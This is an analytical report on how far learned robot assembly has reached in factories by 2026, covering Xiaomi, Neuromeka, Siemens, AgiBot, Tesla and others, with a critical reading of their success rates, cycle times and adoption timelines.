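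The accuracy target was fairly strict for loading. To place all three parts correctly in 99% of cycles, the robot has to succeed with about 99.7% of individual parts. But the 5 mm placement tolerance was generous, at least 12 times the clearance of the industrial connectors in *SHaRe-RL*. The robot had about two seconds to place each part.

Figure describes this as a production deployment in which the robot worked ten-hour shifts, Monday to Friday, on an active line and contributed to more than 30,000 BMW X3s. Figure then retired the model. Its forearm had failed more often than any other hardware component, because three joints and their electronics were packed into a small space that was hard to cool. Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for its successor, Figure 03. In the summer of 2026, Figure 03 completed a parts-sequencing task at a BMW plant, according to 辛's IT168 article *小米机器人亮出4个月“实习成绩单”*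 (2026). Sequencing means putting parts in the order the line needs them, so this job did not involve joining parts either.

### Xiaomi's robots and the self-tapping nuts

In March 2026 Xiaomi published results from a station in its car factory's die-casting workshop, where self-tapping nuts go onto the car's cast floor. According to Humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi Deploys Humanoid Robot in EV Factory for Auto Assembly*, the robot takes nuts from an automatic feeder, sets them on positioning fixtures, and then works with the station's slides and positioning equipment to complete the tightening. TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) calls it a nut "loading" station, which is probably the better description, because the robot does the delicate alignment but does not seem to drive the nut in by itself.

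The robots ran for three hours and kept to the line's fastest cycle time, 76 seconds. They seated the nuts correctly on both sides of the workpiece in 90.2% of cycles. Three hours at that pace is about 142 cycles, so about 14 failed. If failures on the two sides were independent, the success rate for each side was about 95% (0.95² ≈ 0.90).

Xiaomi's president, Lu Weibing, told CNBC that the biggest challenge was keeping up with the pace, according to TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test*. Based on the published figures, reliability appears to have been the larger problem, because the robots met the cycle time but still failed about once every 13 minutes.

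Xiaomi updated its results in July and again in November:

| Date | Task | Length of run | Success rate | Cycle time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Loading nuts on both sides | 3 hours | 90.2% | 76 seconds |
| July | Loading nuts on both sides | Not published | 98% | Not published |
| July | Sorting soft side covers for the centre console | 15-minute video | 90% | Not published |
| July | Folding and returning parts bins | Not published | 90% | Not published |
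| November | Sorting the same covers | 8 hours | Not published | Not published |

The success rate on the nut task rose from 90.2% to 98%. At 76 seconds a cycle, a station completes about 758 cycles in a 16-hour day, so failures would fall from about 74 a day to 15. Xiaomi put the robot one percentage point behind its human workers, who would therefore fail about eight times a day. Xiaomi evidently accepts more failures at this station than the 99.9% standard for a long chain of steps would allow, perhaps because a nut is easy to replace.

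It is harder to tell how close the robot comes to human performance. Humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* notes that Xiaomi did not report the cycle time, the number of parts or the robot's degree of autonomy. If the July test was as long as the one in March, 98% means about three failures in 142 cycles, which is compatible with a true success rate from 94% to 99.6%. The robot could also have reached 98% by working more slowly.

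The eight-hour run in November tested endurance on a different task, kitting. Two humanoids took long, soft plastic covers out of bins and slid them into narrow slots in a rack. The covers can jam, but QbitAI's *人形机器人开始拼真活* (2026), an admiring account, reports that the robots freed them without help from the safety staff standing by. The humanoids also took turns at the charger, and a small wheeled robot picked up dropped parts. The humanoids were connected to the factory's production software, so full carts left and empty ones arrived without anyone calling them.

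Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026) reports that the robots met the station's requirements for the day. But *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* (Maxam, 2026) notes that Xiaomi gave neither the number of covers nor a success rate. The longest published run for nuts is still three hours. This fits a pilot better than a production deployment, since Xiaomi has not indicated that the line depends on the robots.

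In March Xiaomi was also testing a station where a robot fits the emblem to the front of the car, according to ChinaEVHome's *Xiaomi Humanoid Robot Hits 90.2% Success Rate in Auto Factory Pilot* (2026). That would clearly be assembly, whereas both tasks Xiaomi added in July were handling.

### How the nut-loading robot works

Xiaomi has given more detail about its nut station than the other companies have about theirs. The nut is awkward to place because it has splines, or ridges, on the inside and sits at a slightly different angle in the gripper each time. The pin it has to fit over is also magnetic, so it pulls the nut sideways as the hand approaches.

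The robot has a camera in its head, another at its wrist and pressure sensors in its fingertips, and it measures the angles of its own joints. The hand hides part of the nut from the cameras during the last few millimetres, and touch helps to fill that gap. The control software has three layers:

1. **A policy** chooses the arm and hand movements. It is based on *Xiaomi-Robotics-0*, a VLA with 4.7 billion parameters.
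2. **A touch network** called TacRefineNet corrects the grip.
3. **A whole-body controller** keeps the robot balanced while it reaches. One part calculates the joint commands in under a millisecond, giving some goals strict priority over others. Another part learned to balance in simulation, through hundreds of millions of random disturbances.

Xiaomi first trained the policy on a large collection of robot movements, together with images and text. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) also describes training for asynchronous execution, in which the model calculates the next movements while the robot carries out the current ones, so the hand doesn't have to pause. The model runs on a consumer graphics card, so a factory could keep it next to the robot and avoid the network delays that make cloud control risky for insertion.

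Xiaomi then added reinforcement learning, aiming to reduce the number of remote-control demonstrations needed. One network, the actor, generates movements, and a second, the critic, estimates how well they will turn out, much like the Q-values in the 2017 peg experiment. Training starts with recorded attempts and continues with new ones. Xiaomi does not appear to have published how many demonstrations were needed for the nut task.

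Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *TacRefineNet*, explain the touch network. It compares the pressure pattern the fingers feel now with the pattern they would feel in a good grip, and predicts how to move the wrist:

Δ = f(T, q, T*, q*)

T is the current pressure pattern, q is the set of finger-joint angles, the starred versions describe the target grip, and Δ is the correction. The hand opens, moves by Δ, closes and compares its grip with the target again. Micropsi's positioning skill uses the same idea, but with vision instead of touch.

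The method makes good use of data because any two recorded grips of the same object can serve as start and target, in either order. A hundred grips of one object provide 9,900 pairs. Wang and colleagues collected 156,007 simulated grips of 15 plates, discs and rods, then used the network on a real hand without further training. The objects did not include splined nuts, so the study does not show how well the network handles them.

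Xiaomi has said less about how the robot detects a failed fastening. 辛 reports that at the cover station, the robot senses resistance when a cover will not go in, shifts its hand slightly and tries again. The fingertip sensors could detect a badly seated nut in a similar way, and so could the tightening equipment, since a crossed thread usually changes the torque. Xiaomi has not confirmed that it uses either method, or said whether its 98% includes nuts seated on a second attempt. Detection matters because an unnoticed loose nut can end up in a finished car.

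In July Xiaomi introduced a successor, which *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes as trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world movements. Much of the first stage of training comes from people using hand-held grippers, so it does not require a robot. Training adjusts the model's numbers, θ, to raise the average of

log π_θ(a_t, …, a_t+H | o_t, l)

Here o_t is what the robot senses at time t, l is the instruction, and a_t to a_t+H is a short run of movements that a person or robot actually made. The formula rewards the model for giving those movements a high probability, so the model can learn several good ways to move without averaging them. Xiaomi has tested this model on tidying rooms in staff apartments. It is unclear whether the model also controlled the robots during the eight-hour factory shift.

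### AgiBot and a unit for robot work

AgiBot, based in Shanghai, has built far more robots than it has documented in factory jobs. Yicai's *给机器人算“绩效”* (2026) reports that the company shipped 9,700 robots in the first half of 2026, more than 43% of the world market by an outside firm's count, and finished its 20,000th in September. Its best-known electronics customer is Longcheer, which makes phones and tablets for other brands. At Longcheer's plant in Nanchang, AgiBot's robots load and unload a production line, moving products between stations where machines and people do the assembly.

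In August 2025 the car-parts maker Fulin P.M. bought nearly 100 of AgiBot's A2-W robots, which have two arms and a wheeled base, for its factory in Mianyang. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (2025) calls this China's first large-scale commercial deployment of such robots. The price was tens of millions of yuan, or a few hundred thousand yuan per robot. The purchase is evidence of demand for the robots, but not that they do assembly work.

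In October 2026 AgiBot proposed a unit called the Worken for measuring what its robots achieve:

Worken = active robots × autonomous hours × output compared with a person

Ten robots that each work autonomously for eight hours at half a person's output would count as 10 × 8 × 0.5 = 40 Worken, equivalent to 40 hours of human work. This measure is more informative than a shipment count because it excludes robots in storage or under remote control. AGIBOT (2026) calls the measure a "proposed framework", and so far the company uses it only internally.

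The largest total AgiBot announced was 33,480 Worken for 300 robots that perform and guide visitors at a theme park, or about 112 per robot. AgiBot also calculates Worken for the Longcheer line, but Yicai's report gives no total, success rate or cycle time for it. The comparison with a person is easier to define for loading trays than for entertaining visitors. O'Shei (2026), in *Measuring robot fleets by autonomous hours over shipments*, expects this comparison to be the contentious part because it depends on how narrowly a company defines the task.

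The formula also leaves out the people who look after the robots. AgiBot's co-founder, Peng Zhihui, said customers would never get their money back if every robot came with a "nanny". Wang Chuang, an AgiBot executive, said deployments began with one attendant per robot and had reached one for every three, with a goal of one for every ten by the end of 2026. With three robots per attendant, each robot has to do more than a third of a person's work for the group to produce more than the attendant could alone, and with ten the threshold falls to a tenth.

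### Tesla's Optimus and its dates

Tesla has promised more humanoids than anyone else and has published little about their factory work. On 21 October 2026, Elon Musk told investors that "early production" of its Optimus robot had begun in Fremont, California. Owens reports in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (2026) that Tesla has installed most of a line designed to build a million robots a year. Musk expected reaching that rate to take a year or more. Deliveries to customers could start in 2027, at first for industrial uses.

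These dates are later than Musk's earlier ones. On Tesla's earnings call in April 2024, he expected Optimus to be doing useful work in Tesla's factory by the end of that year and thought outside sales might begin by the end of 2025. In January 2025, he was confident that several thousand robots would be doing useful things by the end of the year. In January 2026, according to 辛, he admitted that Optimus could not yet do really useful production work. The date for outside sales moved back by one to two years in the two and a half years after April 2024.

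Tesla has progressed from building only prototypes to producing Optimus on a factory line, but the line's capacity does not indicate what the robots can do. There is no good public evidence that Optimus assembles anything in Tesla's plants.

### Whether assembly needs a human shape

The main argument for humanoids is that factories built their manual stations for people, so a robot with a person's reach and hands could use the same bench, tools and aisles. This might reduce the engineering cost at each site. Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, argues that a humanoid can move between many different jobs without hardware changes, according to QbitAI. Xiaomi's record partly supports this, since its robots went from handling nuts to handling covers and bins within a few months. The humanoid body also helped the robot reach a cover at the far side of a bin, by leaning forward and steadying itself with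 one hand on the edge.

At a bench where the work stays in place, legs mostly add problems. An error of 0.1 degrees at the ankle moves a hand 1.2 metres above it by about 2 mm, several times the clearance of a typical industrial connector. The robot can correct this with cameras and touch, but an arm bolted to the floor largely avoids it. A fixed arm also runs on mains power, so it doesn't need to stop to charge. Xiaomi's robots stopped to charge twice in eight hours, according to a blog post that Maxam cites.

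Fixed arms should usually be cheaper for the same job because they have far fewer parts. An ordinary industrial arm has six joints, while the hand Xiaomi presented in October has 21 by itself. More joints also mean more parts that can break, as Figure found with its forearms. Mass production could narrow the price gap, which is presumably why Tesla is building such a large line. eWeek's *Xiaomi’s New Humanoid Robot Installs Nuts, Sorts Panels in EV Factory Trial* concludes from Xiaomi's figures that humanoids are still far from working alongside conventional machinery at scale.

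A humanoid's flexibility is also less useful on a busy line. If a car leaves the line every 76 seconds, every station needs its worker or robot all day, so one humanoid cannot cover five stations by walking between them. Flexibility helps when the car model changes, another robot breaks down or a station has work for only part of the day. A factory that makes many products in small lots would benefit more, but most published trials have been in large plants.

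Companies are already mixing humanoid and simpler designs. AgiBot put its A2-W on wheels, and Skild's software at Foxconn runs on two-armed robots. For most bench assembly, two good arms with cameras and force sensing probably offer most of what a humanoid would, without needing to balance.

Legs and a humanlike body make more sense for work inside the car, where a person has to climb in, bend and reach around the seats. Those jobs are also among the hardest to automate. IT之家's *小米机器人首次完成汽车工厂8小时产线级作业验证* (2026) lists wiring-harness installation and cabin assembly as two jobs that humanoids are unlikely to master soon. Xiaomi is collecting data on manual assembly to train its new robot hand, and has recorded and analysed 1,827 of the 2,579 standard work procedures from 16 sections of its final-assembly shop.

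## 2026: measured results from live production lines

Xiaomi did not publish how many parts its humanoids handled in their eight-hour shift or how often they failed. Neuromeka, a Korean robot maker, has published both figures for an assembly run of 5 hours and 10 minutes. Kim and colleagues, all Neuromeka employees, set up a station on the electric-motor line at the company's Pohang factory to insert and solder the motors' power cables.

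Each motor has a red, a black and a white power cable. The tip of each cable has to enter a hole in the motor's circuit board with a clearance of 0.3 to 0.6 mm, and then be soldered. Dedicated machines already did the rest of the line's work, such as winding coils and welding stators (the stationary parts of the motors). Skilled workers still handled the cables because the cables bend and the holes are in a slightly different place each time.

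### What Neuromeka programmed and what it trained

The station has two six-jointed arms, one with a gripper and the other with a soldering iron. An ordinary program, the scheduler, runs the steps in a fixed order and determines what happens when a step fails. It replays recorded motions where positions are predictable and calls a trained network only where they are not.

| Step | What controls it | Training data |
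|---|---|---|
| Load motors and cables | A worker | None |
| Grasp a motor | Learned motion, then a fixed descent | 8 minutes |
| Place it in the holder | Fixed motion | None |
| Find the three holes | Learned perception | 9 minutes |
| Insert each cable | Learned motion, with a programmed retry | 20 minutes |
| Bring the soldering iron to the joint | Learned motion | 4 minutes |
| Clean the iron's tip | Fixed motion | None |
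| Inspect and remove the motor | A worker | None |

The motors lie on a table at random angles, and the gripper has to pick each one up with its holes facing the camera. An operator trains the network in much the same way as one of Micropsi's positioning skills, by steering the gripper around the correct pose while the wrist camera records. The network predicts the shift and rotation needed, and the robot keeps adjusting until the predicted correction is under 5 mm and half a degree. Five millimetres is close enough because the robot locates the holes again before it inserts anything.

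Insertion uses imitation learning. Two fixed cameras view the motor, and a small network marks the holes in their images. The scheduler picks a hole. The insertion policy then receives the hole's coordinates, a 60×60-pixel image of the area around the hole from each camera, and the gripper's position. It predicts half a second of movement, carries out the first half, then predicts again from new observations. One policy can serve all three holes because they look much alike close up. The cropping keeps most of the cables already in place out of view.

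The cameras often can't show whether a cable is stuck, so a load cell (a force sensor) under the motor measures how hard the cable is pressing. When the force gets too high, the robot pulls the cable back by a random distance between 2.5 and 4 mm and tries again. If the insertion runs past a time limit, the robot throws the cable away and takes a new one. Both rules are ordinary programming, and the policy would have been much less useful without them.

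### Two failures in 324 operations

The station processed 108 motors, which took 324 insert-and-solder operations, and 322 of those (99.4%) succeeded. Kim and colleagues call this a pass rate on product-level tests, but it is a rate per operation, not per motor. Their supplement shows that both failed joints were on black cables. Each motor has only one black cable, so the failures were on two different motors, and the other 106 (98.1%) had no failed joint.

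Both failures happened the same way. The cable tip landed on the edge of the hole, bent as the robot pushed down, and then snapped in. The snap made the cable vibrate. For a moment it was fully inserted, and the policy's second output, an estimate of whether the job is done, rose above its threshold of 0.95. The scheduler stopped the insertion at once, and the cable settled back to a half-inserted position.

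The supplement also reports that 0.9% of insertions, or three cables, timed out. The robot dealt with these by itself, so they don't count as failures.

| What is counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Operations that succeeded | 322 of 324 (99.4%) |
| Motors with no failed operation | 106 of 108 (98.1%) |
| Operations that succeeded with the first cable | About 319 of 324 (98.5%) |

With two failures in 324 operations, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.9% per operation. That limit is far tighter than a 20-trial laboratory test can give, but all the operations took place in one run, with that day's batch of cables.

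A 99.4% success rate falls short of the 99.9% per step that a long chain of assembly steps needs. It may still be acceptable here because mistakes are quick to find and repair. An operator found both bad joints during routine inspection and repaired each in about 47 seconds. At the same pace and failure rate, the robot would perform about 1,000 operations in a 16-hour day and fail about six times, requiring less than five minutes of repairs. The factory already tests every motor's wiring, so it does not need extra inspectors to catch the robot's mistakes. On a line without such a test, about six loose cables a day would reach the next station.

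The joints that the robot completed passed the line's usual tests, in which a worker hangs a 2.5 kg load from the soldered cables for a minute and measures the electrical resistance between them. The team also asked 50 people to choose the two best-looking motors out of six without telling them which two the robot had soldered. The robot's motors got 78 of the 100 votes, against about 33 expected by chance. However, the comparison included only two of the robot's motors, and some of the volunteers were Neuromeka staff.

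### How fast the station was

Kim and colleagues report an average cycle of 159 seconds for the robot and 141 seconds for the human workers. The robot's figure is nominal, meaning it excludes the time the robot spent slowing down or waiting when people came close. The whole run lasted 18,600 seconds, or 172 seconds per motor.

Even that total leaves out three stoppages. Solder jammed in the feeder once, and the operator twice forgot to load cables. The supplement gives typical recovery times of 310 seconds for a jam and 16 seconds for missing cables. If these stoppages took that long, they would add less than six minutes altogether.

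| Measure | Seconds per motor |
|---|---|
| Worker, while working | 141 |
| Robot, without interruptions | 159 |
| Worker, including breaks | About 169 |
| Robot, on the line | 172 |
| Robot, with the three stoppages | About 175 |

Workers at the plant rest for ten minutes in every hour to comply with Korean law, so Kim and colleagues project that a robot working alone would overtake a worker after about an hour. However, they base this on the 159-second cycle. At 172 seconds, the robot would finish about 167 motors in an eight-hour shift and the worker about 170.

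Much of the difference between 159 and 172 seconds comes from working without a fence. A laser scanner scans the area, and a network trained on equal shares of simulated and real scans predicts where there are people or objects. The robot slows to 70% of its normal speed when someone comes near the table and stops when someone reaches into the work area. When the team replayed recordings from ten motors, this system added 9% to the production time. A simple rule that stops the robot whenever anything comes within 20 cm of the table would have added 23%.

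Kim and colleagues describe the safety system as an uncertified research prototype. At the reduced speed, a collision with a person's arm or chest would stay within the energy limits they used, but a blow to the face would exceed them. They consider this unlikely because the robot arms work below head height, and calculate that slowing to 43% would bring such a blow within the limit. A customer would probably want a certified system or a fence.

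### Where the productivity gain comes from

A robot that is no faster than a person benefits the factory only if the person does something else in the meantime. Before, one worker soldered and then inspected each motor, which took about 319 seconds. With the robot soldering, the worker can inspect finished motors while the next one is in progress. Kim and colleagues estimate that this would cut the time to 160 to 176 seconds per motor and raise output by 81% to 99%.

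A second worker would have brought about the same improvement, so the robot saves one person's labour. The estimate may also be slightly optimistic. If soldering takes 141 of the original 319 seconds, the remaining work takes 178, and the worker would become the bottleneck if they still needed all of that time.

The team then calculates how the saving would affect total output. Making one motor takes 3,197 seconds, and cutting that to between 3,038 and 3,054 seconds would raise output by 4.7% to 5.2%. This calculation suits a workshop where the same people do every step on each motor. On a line whose stations work in parallel, the slowest station limits output, so faster soldering would help only if soldering was the slowest step, in which case the gain could be much larger than 5%.

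### A year of work behind 20 minutes of data

The short training times are impressive, but it took the team more than a year of development to get there. For cable insertion alone, it went through five approaches:

1. A conventional program with depth cameras failed because the cameras measured thin cables and shiny holes poorly.
2. Reinforcement learning on the real robot often settled on poor solutions and needed a lot of human help. In the team's experience, practice on the real equipment also kept damaging cable tips and soldering-iron tips.
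3. Imitation learning from whole camera images had a low success rate because the cables already soldered in place distracted the policy.
4. Imitation learning from cropped images worked better, but cables still got stuck.
5. Adding the load cell and the retry gave the final version.

The engineers spent that year working out which sensor inputs the network needed. Commercially, whether the next station would also take a year matters more than the 20 minutes. Neuromeka has reproduced the soldering process on a second workstation with a different robot, keeping the same controllers and adjusting the recorded positions. It has also applied the method to brushing sauce on chicken pieces. Kim and colleagues present both as illustrations and give no success rates or set-up times.

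The factory result also comes from a single run in Neuromeka's own plant, with its own robots, and no outsider checked it. People loaded the motors and cables and took away finished motors every 10 to 20 minutes, and the robot could not detect when its cable holder was empty. The run is best described as a pilot because, although the motors went through the line's normal tests, Neuromeka has not shown that the line came to rely on the station afterwards.

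Since the run, the team has added checks for eight kinds of fault. The robot now waits until a cable has appeared fully inserted for half a second before moving on. This check caught every premature stop in later tests. The check for bad soldering has a detection rate of only 78%, so people still need to inspect the joints. Neuromeka has not reported another long run with these checks in place.

### Dividing the task or training one policy

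Neuromeka's hybrid station uses learning for a few short steps inside a conventional program. The alternative is an end-to-end policy, a single network that uses sensor readings to control the whole job. Developers of robot foundation models mostly favour end-to-end policies because they could save engineers from dividing each new task into steps.

Kim and colleagues compared their controllers with other methods, running 150 trials of each method on each task and using the same amount of training data. Their controllers succeeded more than 99% of the time on every task. The conventional program with depth cameras succeeded about 65% of the time on insertion and soldering. Plain imitation learning and π0.5, the VLA from Physical Intelligence, did worse than the conventional program on insertion. In the grasping test, both usually reached the motor but often gripped it at the wrong angle.

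This is good evidence against relying on a general model's pretraining with only 20 minutes of demonstrations, but weaker evidence of what π0.5 could do with several hours. The conventional program might also have done much better with an expensive industrial 3D camera, which the team did not try.

The team also did not test an end-to-end station. It trained π0.5 and the plain imitation policy for the separate steps, because demonstrating the full process would have required an operator to steer the robot precisely for more than five minutes without a pause. So the comparison mainly shows the value of giving a network simple, well-chosen inputs.

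Both failures on the line happened where the learned part hands over to the program. A single policy that kept monitoring the cable might have detected it slipping back and pushed it in again. However, the engineers could find the cause by looking at one number, the predicted chance of success, and could fix it with a half-second delay instead of retraining. With an end-to-end policy, they would probably have had to collect more demonstrations and test the whole job again.

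The hybrid approach depends on a task that divides neatly into steps. Kim and colleagues expect jobs without clear steps or clear visual landmarks to need much more data. Similarly, Kal Mos told Machine Design that Siemens prefers narrow uses because developers can train robots for them more effectively and reliably.

### The packaging trial at Erlangen

The Siemens trial of packing bags of accessories into boxes came closer to end-to-end control. It is one of the few detailed accounts of a VLA on a factory floor, although packaging is not assembly because nothing gets joined. According to *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*, π0.5 controlled two arms through the whole job. One arm took a transparent bag from a pile and lowered it into a gap beside the product. The other pushed in anything that stuck out and pressed the bag flat so the box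 could close.

Engineers had to adapt the task to the robot. People normally shake the bag to settle its contents and curl it to fit the gap. The team dropped both movements because they were hard to demonstrate consistently by remote control, and because π0.5 has no memory, which makes a repeated motion like shaking difficult to learn. The team needed around 900 demonstrations in the laboratory to find a routine that worked, before the 2,535 on the factory floor.

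On site, the team began with easy conditions and removed the simplifications one by one:

| Data collected | Demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Few bags, contents settled, every bag easy to reach | 693 |
| Some bags needing to be moved before the robot could grasp them | 199 |
| Full piles of scrambled bags | 1,401 |
| Recovery from mistakes | 242 |

The final test included two trials under realistic conditions. In each, the robot had to empty a bin of 30 bags, with one minute per bag. The breakdown of failures implies that it succeeded a little more than half the time. In one trial, some types of failure each made up 7.7% of failures, or one in 13, and the other percentages also fit 13 failures per trial. That would leave 17 successes out of 30, or 57%. The percentages would also fit 26 failures, but a 13% success rate seems unlikely for a policy that had needed 70% to pass the earlier rounds.

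In 65% of the failures, some of the bag's contents ended up on top of the product. The robot picked up several bags at once in 23%, did not get the bag fully into the box in 15%, and grasped it badly or not at all in 15%. Some attempts went wrong in more than one way. Several of these are perception problems. The edges of transparent bags are hard to tell apart in a pile, and the wrist camera had a poor view of the gap.

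Beyond its work on the model, the team printed special fingertips for the grippers, built a smoother remote-control system with collision avoidance, and used asynchronous execution, as Xiaomi did, to keep the robot moving smoothly. People reviewed every demonstration and removed the faulty ones, which made up less than 5%.

Siemens used about ten hours of factory data, and Neuromeka used about 41 minutes for its task controllers. These figures don't fairly compare the two designs, because a pile of scrambled bags varies far more than a circuit board in a holder. But the Siemens trial shows that a pretrained model can still need weeks of work at one station. Both teams used π0.5, and Physical Intelligence has since released newer models, so either test might go better if repeated today.

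### Assembly tests away from the line

Neuromeka appears to have published the most complete counts of any 2026 study of learned assembly on a live line. Nvidia gave success rates for its server tester trays, but the reports do not include the number of attempts. AgiBot has described a reinforcement learning system that lets robots learn on the factory floor. I-Connect007 reported the company's claim that its robots learn new skills within tens of minutes and maintain their performance over the long term, but gave no success rate.

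The larger tests took place off the production line. *Simulation-based Learning of Electrical Cabinet Assembly Using Robot Skills* (2026) describes training a robot in simulation to attach terminals to a DIN rail, the metal strip that holds components in an electrical cabinet. It reports 1,034 assembly attempts on a real robot, with the rail moved by up to 5 mm and turned by up to 8 degrees. In the first of three experiments, success rates reached 100% over most of this range and dropped only at the largest rotations. The other two gave almost identical results.

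The test included about three times as many attempts as the Neuromeka run, and it provides better evidence of how much misplacement the robot can tolerate, because the researchers varied the position on purpose. It provides much less evidence about blocked feeders, forgotten parts and people walking past, which accounted for all three of Neuromeka's stoppages and most of its lost time. A laboratory test would normally leave these out.

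Researchers are running similar laboratory tests on VLAs. *On the Efficiency of LoRA Fine-Tuning for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines a way to adapt a model with less computing, by training a small set of added numbers and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. Siemens used the same technique in its first two rounds at Erlangen, then switched to adjusting the whole model. The test tasks include putting a bolt into a round hole, putting one into a hexagonal recess and pressing a bearing into its housing. The scoring gives partial credit, which helps researchers find the weak step, but the scores can't be compared directly with a factory's pass rate.

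### What the survey of foundation models measured

Kube and colleagues, at Siemens and the University of Wuppertal, surveyed 324 robot foundation models. They drew up 149 yes-or-no criteria in eleven areas, based on earlier findings about what factories need. Some criteria concern the model, such as whether it can adapt to a different gripper or detect an attack. Others concern the surrounding system, such as whether it keeps usable logs.

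A language model, GPT-5.1, read each paper and judged one criterion at a time, which made 48,276 decisions. It had to answer no unless the paper contained clear evidence. Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5 had the highest score and met 18 criteria, or 12%. Most of the others' strengths were in the same few areas:

| Area | Models meeting at least one criterion | Average share of criteria met |
|---|---|---|
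| Adaptability | 76% | 8.9% |
| Benchmarking | 75% | 9.9% |
| Use of data | 71% | 9.7% |
| Robustness and reliability | 17% | 1.6% |
| Precision | 17% | 1.4% |
| Cost and integration | 7% | 0.8% |
| Working with people | 5% | 0.7% |
| Real-time performance | 5% | 0.5% |
| Safety and compliance | 3% | 0.3% |

An expert checked GPT-5.1's scoring of three papers and agreed with 96.6% of 447 decisions. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the expert judged only 31 criteria to be met, so a program that always answered no would have agreed 93% of the time. GPT-5.1 missed seven of the 31 and wrongly accepted eight others. Kube and colleagues treat the scores as a cautious lower limit, but in these three papers the errors almost cancelled out, and GPT-5.1 counted 32 criteria as met to the expert's 31. The individual decisions are less trustworthy than the general pattern that researchers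 have concentrated on making models flexible and have written little about making them safe, fast and easy to install.

The survey counts anything undocumented as missing, so its scores do not measure how close commercial robots are to factory use. Research papers describe what is new and often leave out routine engineering. A supplier may combine its model with a certified safety controller, a logging system and a support team, none of which would appear in a paper about the model. The survey also cannot score a company that publishes no paper.

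The criteria also reward generality, which a single station may not need. Neuromeka's controllers are not a foundation model and would fail many of the adaptability tests, yet they soldered cables on a live line for five hours. A model that scores much higher might fail to insert one cable. The gaps in safety and real-time performance are harder to dismiss because they also appeared on the factory floor. Neuromeka has yet to certify its safety system, and Siemens had to write extra software to smooth the motions π0.5 produced. Commercial suppliers may have solved these problems, but they have published too little for outsiders to check.

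## How long the steps from demonstration to wide use have taken

Neuromeka's soldering station took more than a year to develop, and it is still only one station. Forecasts of when learned assembly will be common tend to run together three events that could be decades apart:

- one difficult station works well enough for a production line to depend on it;
- a supplier copies that station to other sites, with less engineering each time;
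- robots do most of the assembly that people now do by hand.

Rodney Brooks, the founder of Rethink Robotics, estimates in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026) that a research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically takes another twenty years or more to come into wide use, and hardware takes longer. Reshaping the economy takes over 50 more years of wide use. Brooks thinks many wrong predictions come from jumping between stages like these.

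### Dated steps for six companies

The table gives the earliest dates in the public record up to December 2026. An empty cell means there is no public evidence. Fanuc and Siemens did not name their first buyers, so their dates show when their products were shipping or on offer. Xiaomi represents the humanoid makers because its robots came closest to assembly.

| Company | First demonstration | First product or paying customer | Learned assembly in production | Repeat at another site | Time elapsed |
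|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanuc | December 2015 (bin picking) | April 2018 (bin picking) | | | 28 months to a product; 11 years since the demonstration |
| Siemens | 2018 (lowering a block into a gap) | By May 2023 (warehouse picking) | | | About 5 years to a product; about 8 since the demonstration |
| Vicarious | | By March 2020 (packing) | | | About 10 years from founding to live lines; sold 25 months later |
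| Intrinsic | July 2021 (connector insertion) | | | | 5 years and 5 months since the demonstration |
| Skild | | 2025 (tasks not published) | | | About 2 years from founding to first revenue |
| Xiaomi | March 2026 (loading nuts) | Uses the robots itself | | | 9 months since the demonstration |

Both assembly columns are empty. Skild is the most likely to fill one soon because its software controls robots that assemble server parts for Foxconn, but neither company has shown that a production line relies on those robots.

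Only Fanuc's record covers the full interval from demonstration to wide use for a single skill, picking. The five years at Siemens run from an insertion experiment to a picking product, so they do not measure how long either took to develop. The start-ups' dates suggest that companies now reach customers faster. Skild, which Tutova described as three years old in August 2026, had revenue in 2025, whereas Vicarious took a decade to get that far. But Vicarious spent much of that decade on brain-inspired vision research, while Skild started with methods others had already developed.

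### Why these dates mislead

Six well-known companies are a poor sample. The table leaves out Symbio, whose software helped robots install torque converters on a Ford production line and also ran on lines at Toyota. Including Symbio would add one clear success to the production column and a probable one to the repeat column, although Ford had already automated torque converter installation.

Averaging only the finished intervals would also make the wait look too short. Suppose two of five companies reach production after two years and the other three are still trying after eight. The finished intervals average two years, but the average for all five must be at least (2 + 2 + 8 + 8 + 8)/5 = 5.6 years, and that minimum rises while the other three keep trying.

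Companies that fail usually stop publishing, even if their robots keep working. Rethink closed in 2018, but Brooks mentions in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) that one of its Sawyer arms ran in an Oregon factory until late 2025. The arm had logged 35,236 hours, or about seven years at 16 hours a day, six days a week. Brooks does not describe its job. Most of the Sawyer buyers interviewed had given up on the robot, but it evidently suited at least one user.

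Working systems can also stay secret, because manufacturers do not like to tell competitors how they build things, and this makes adoption look slower than it was. But companies and reporters also make adoption look faster than it was, because they often describe picking, kitting and machine tending as assembly, and they announce projects far more often than they report how the projects ended. Intrinsic and Foxconn, for example, have published no result from their planned pilot. People outside the companies cannot tell how far these errors cancel out.

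### What the robot statistics count

Industry-wide statistics avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on which companies seek publicity. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than in 2024, and had 5 million in use, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). China accounted for 59% of the new robots.

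The International Federation of Robotics does not include a count of assembly robots in those free figures, and sells its data by application with its yearly report. Other published figures give a rough upper limit for 2023. HolonIQ's *Installations of industrial robots by application globally, 2023* (2024), which uses the federation's data, lists nearly 300,000 robots installed for handling. Müller (2025), in *World Robotics 2025*, gives total installations in 2023 as 541,302. That leaves about 240,000 for assembly, welding, painting and everything else, so assembly's share must have been well under 45%.

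Sales by industry are a worse guide to how many robots do assembly. Electronics and car makers, which both do a lot of assembly, bought 47% of the robots installed in 2024. But a robot in a car plant may only weld, and one in an electronics plant may only load a test machine.

The definition of a robot on the International Federation of Robotics website (2026) covers any reprogrammable, automatically controlled manipulator with at least three axes. An arm that replays waypoints counts the same as one that runs a vision-language-action (VLA) model, so even an exact count of assembly robots would not show how many use learning.

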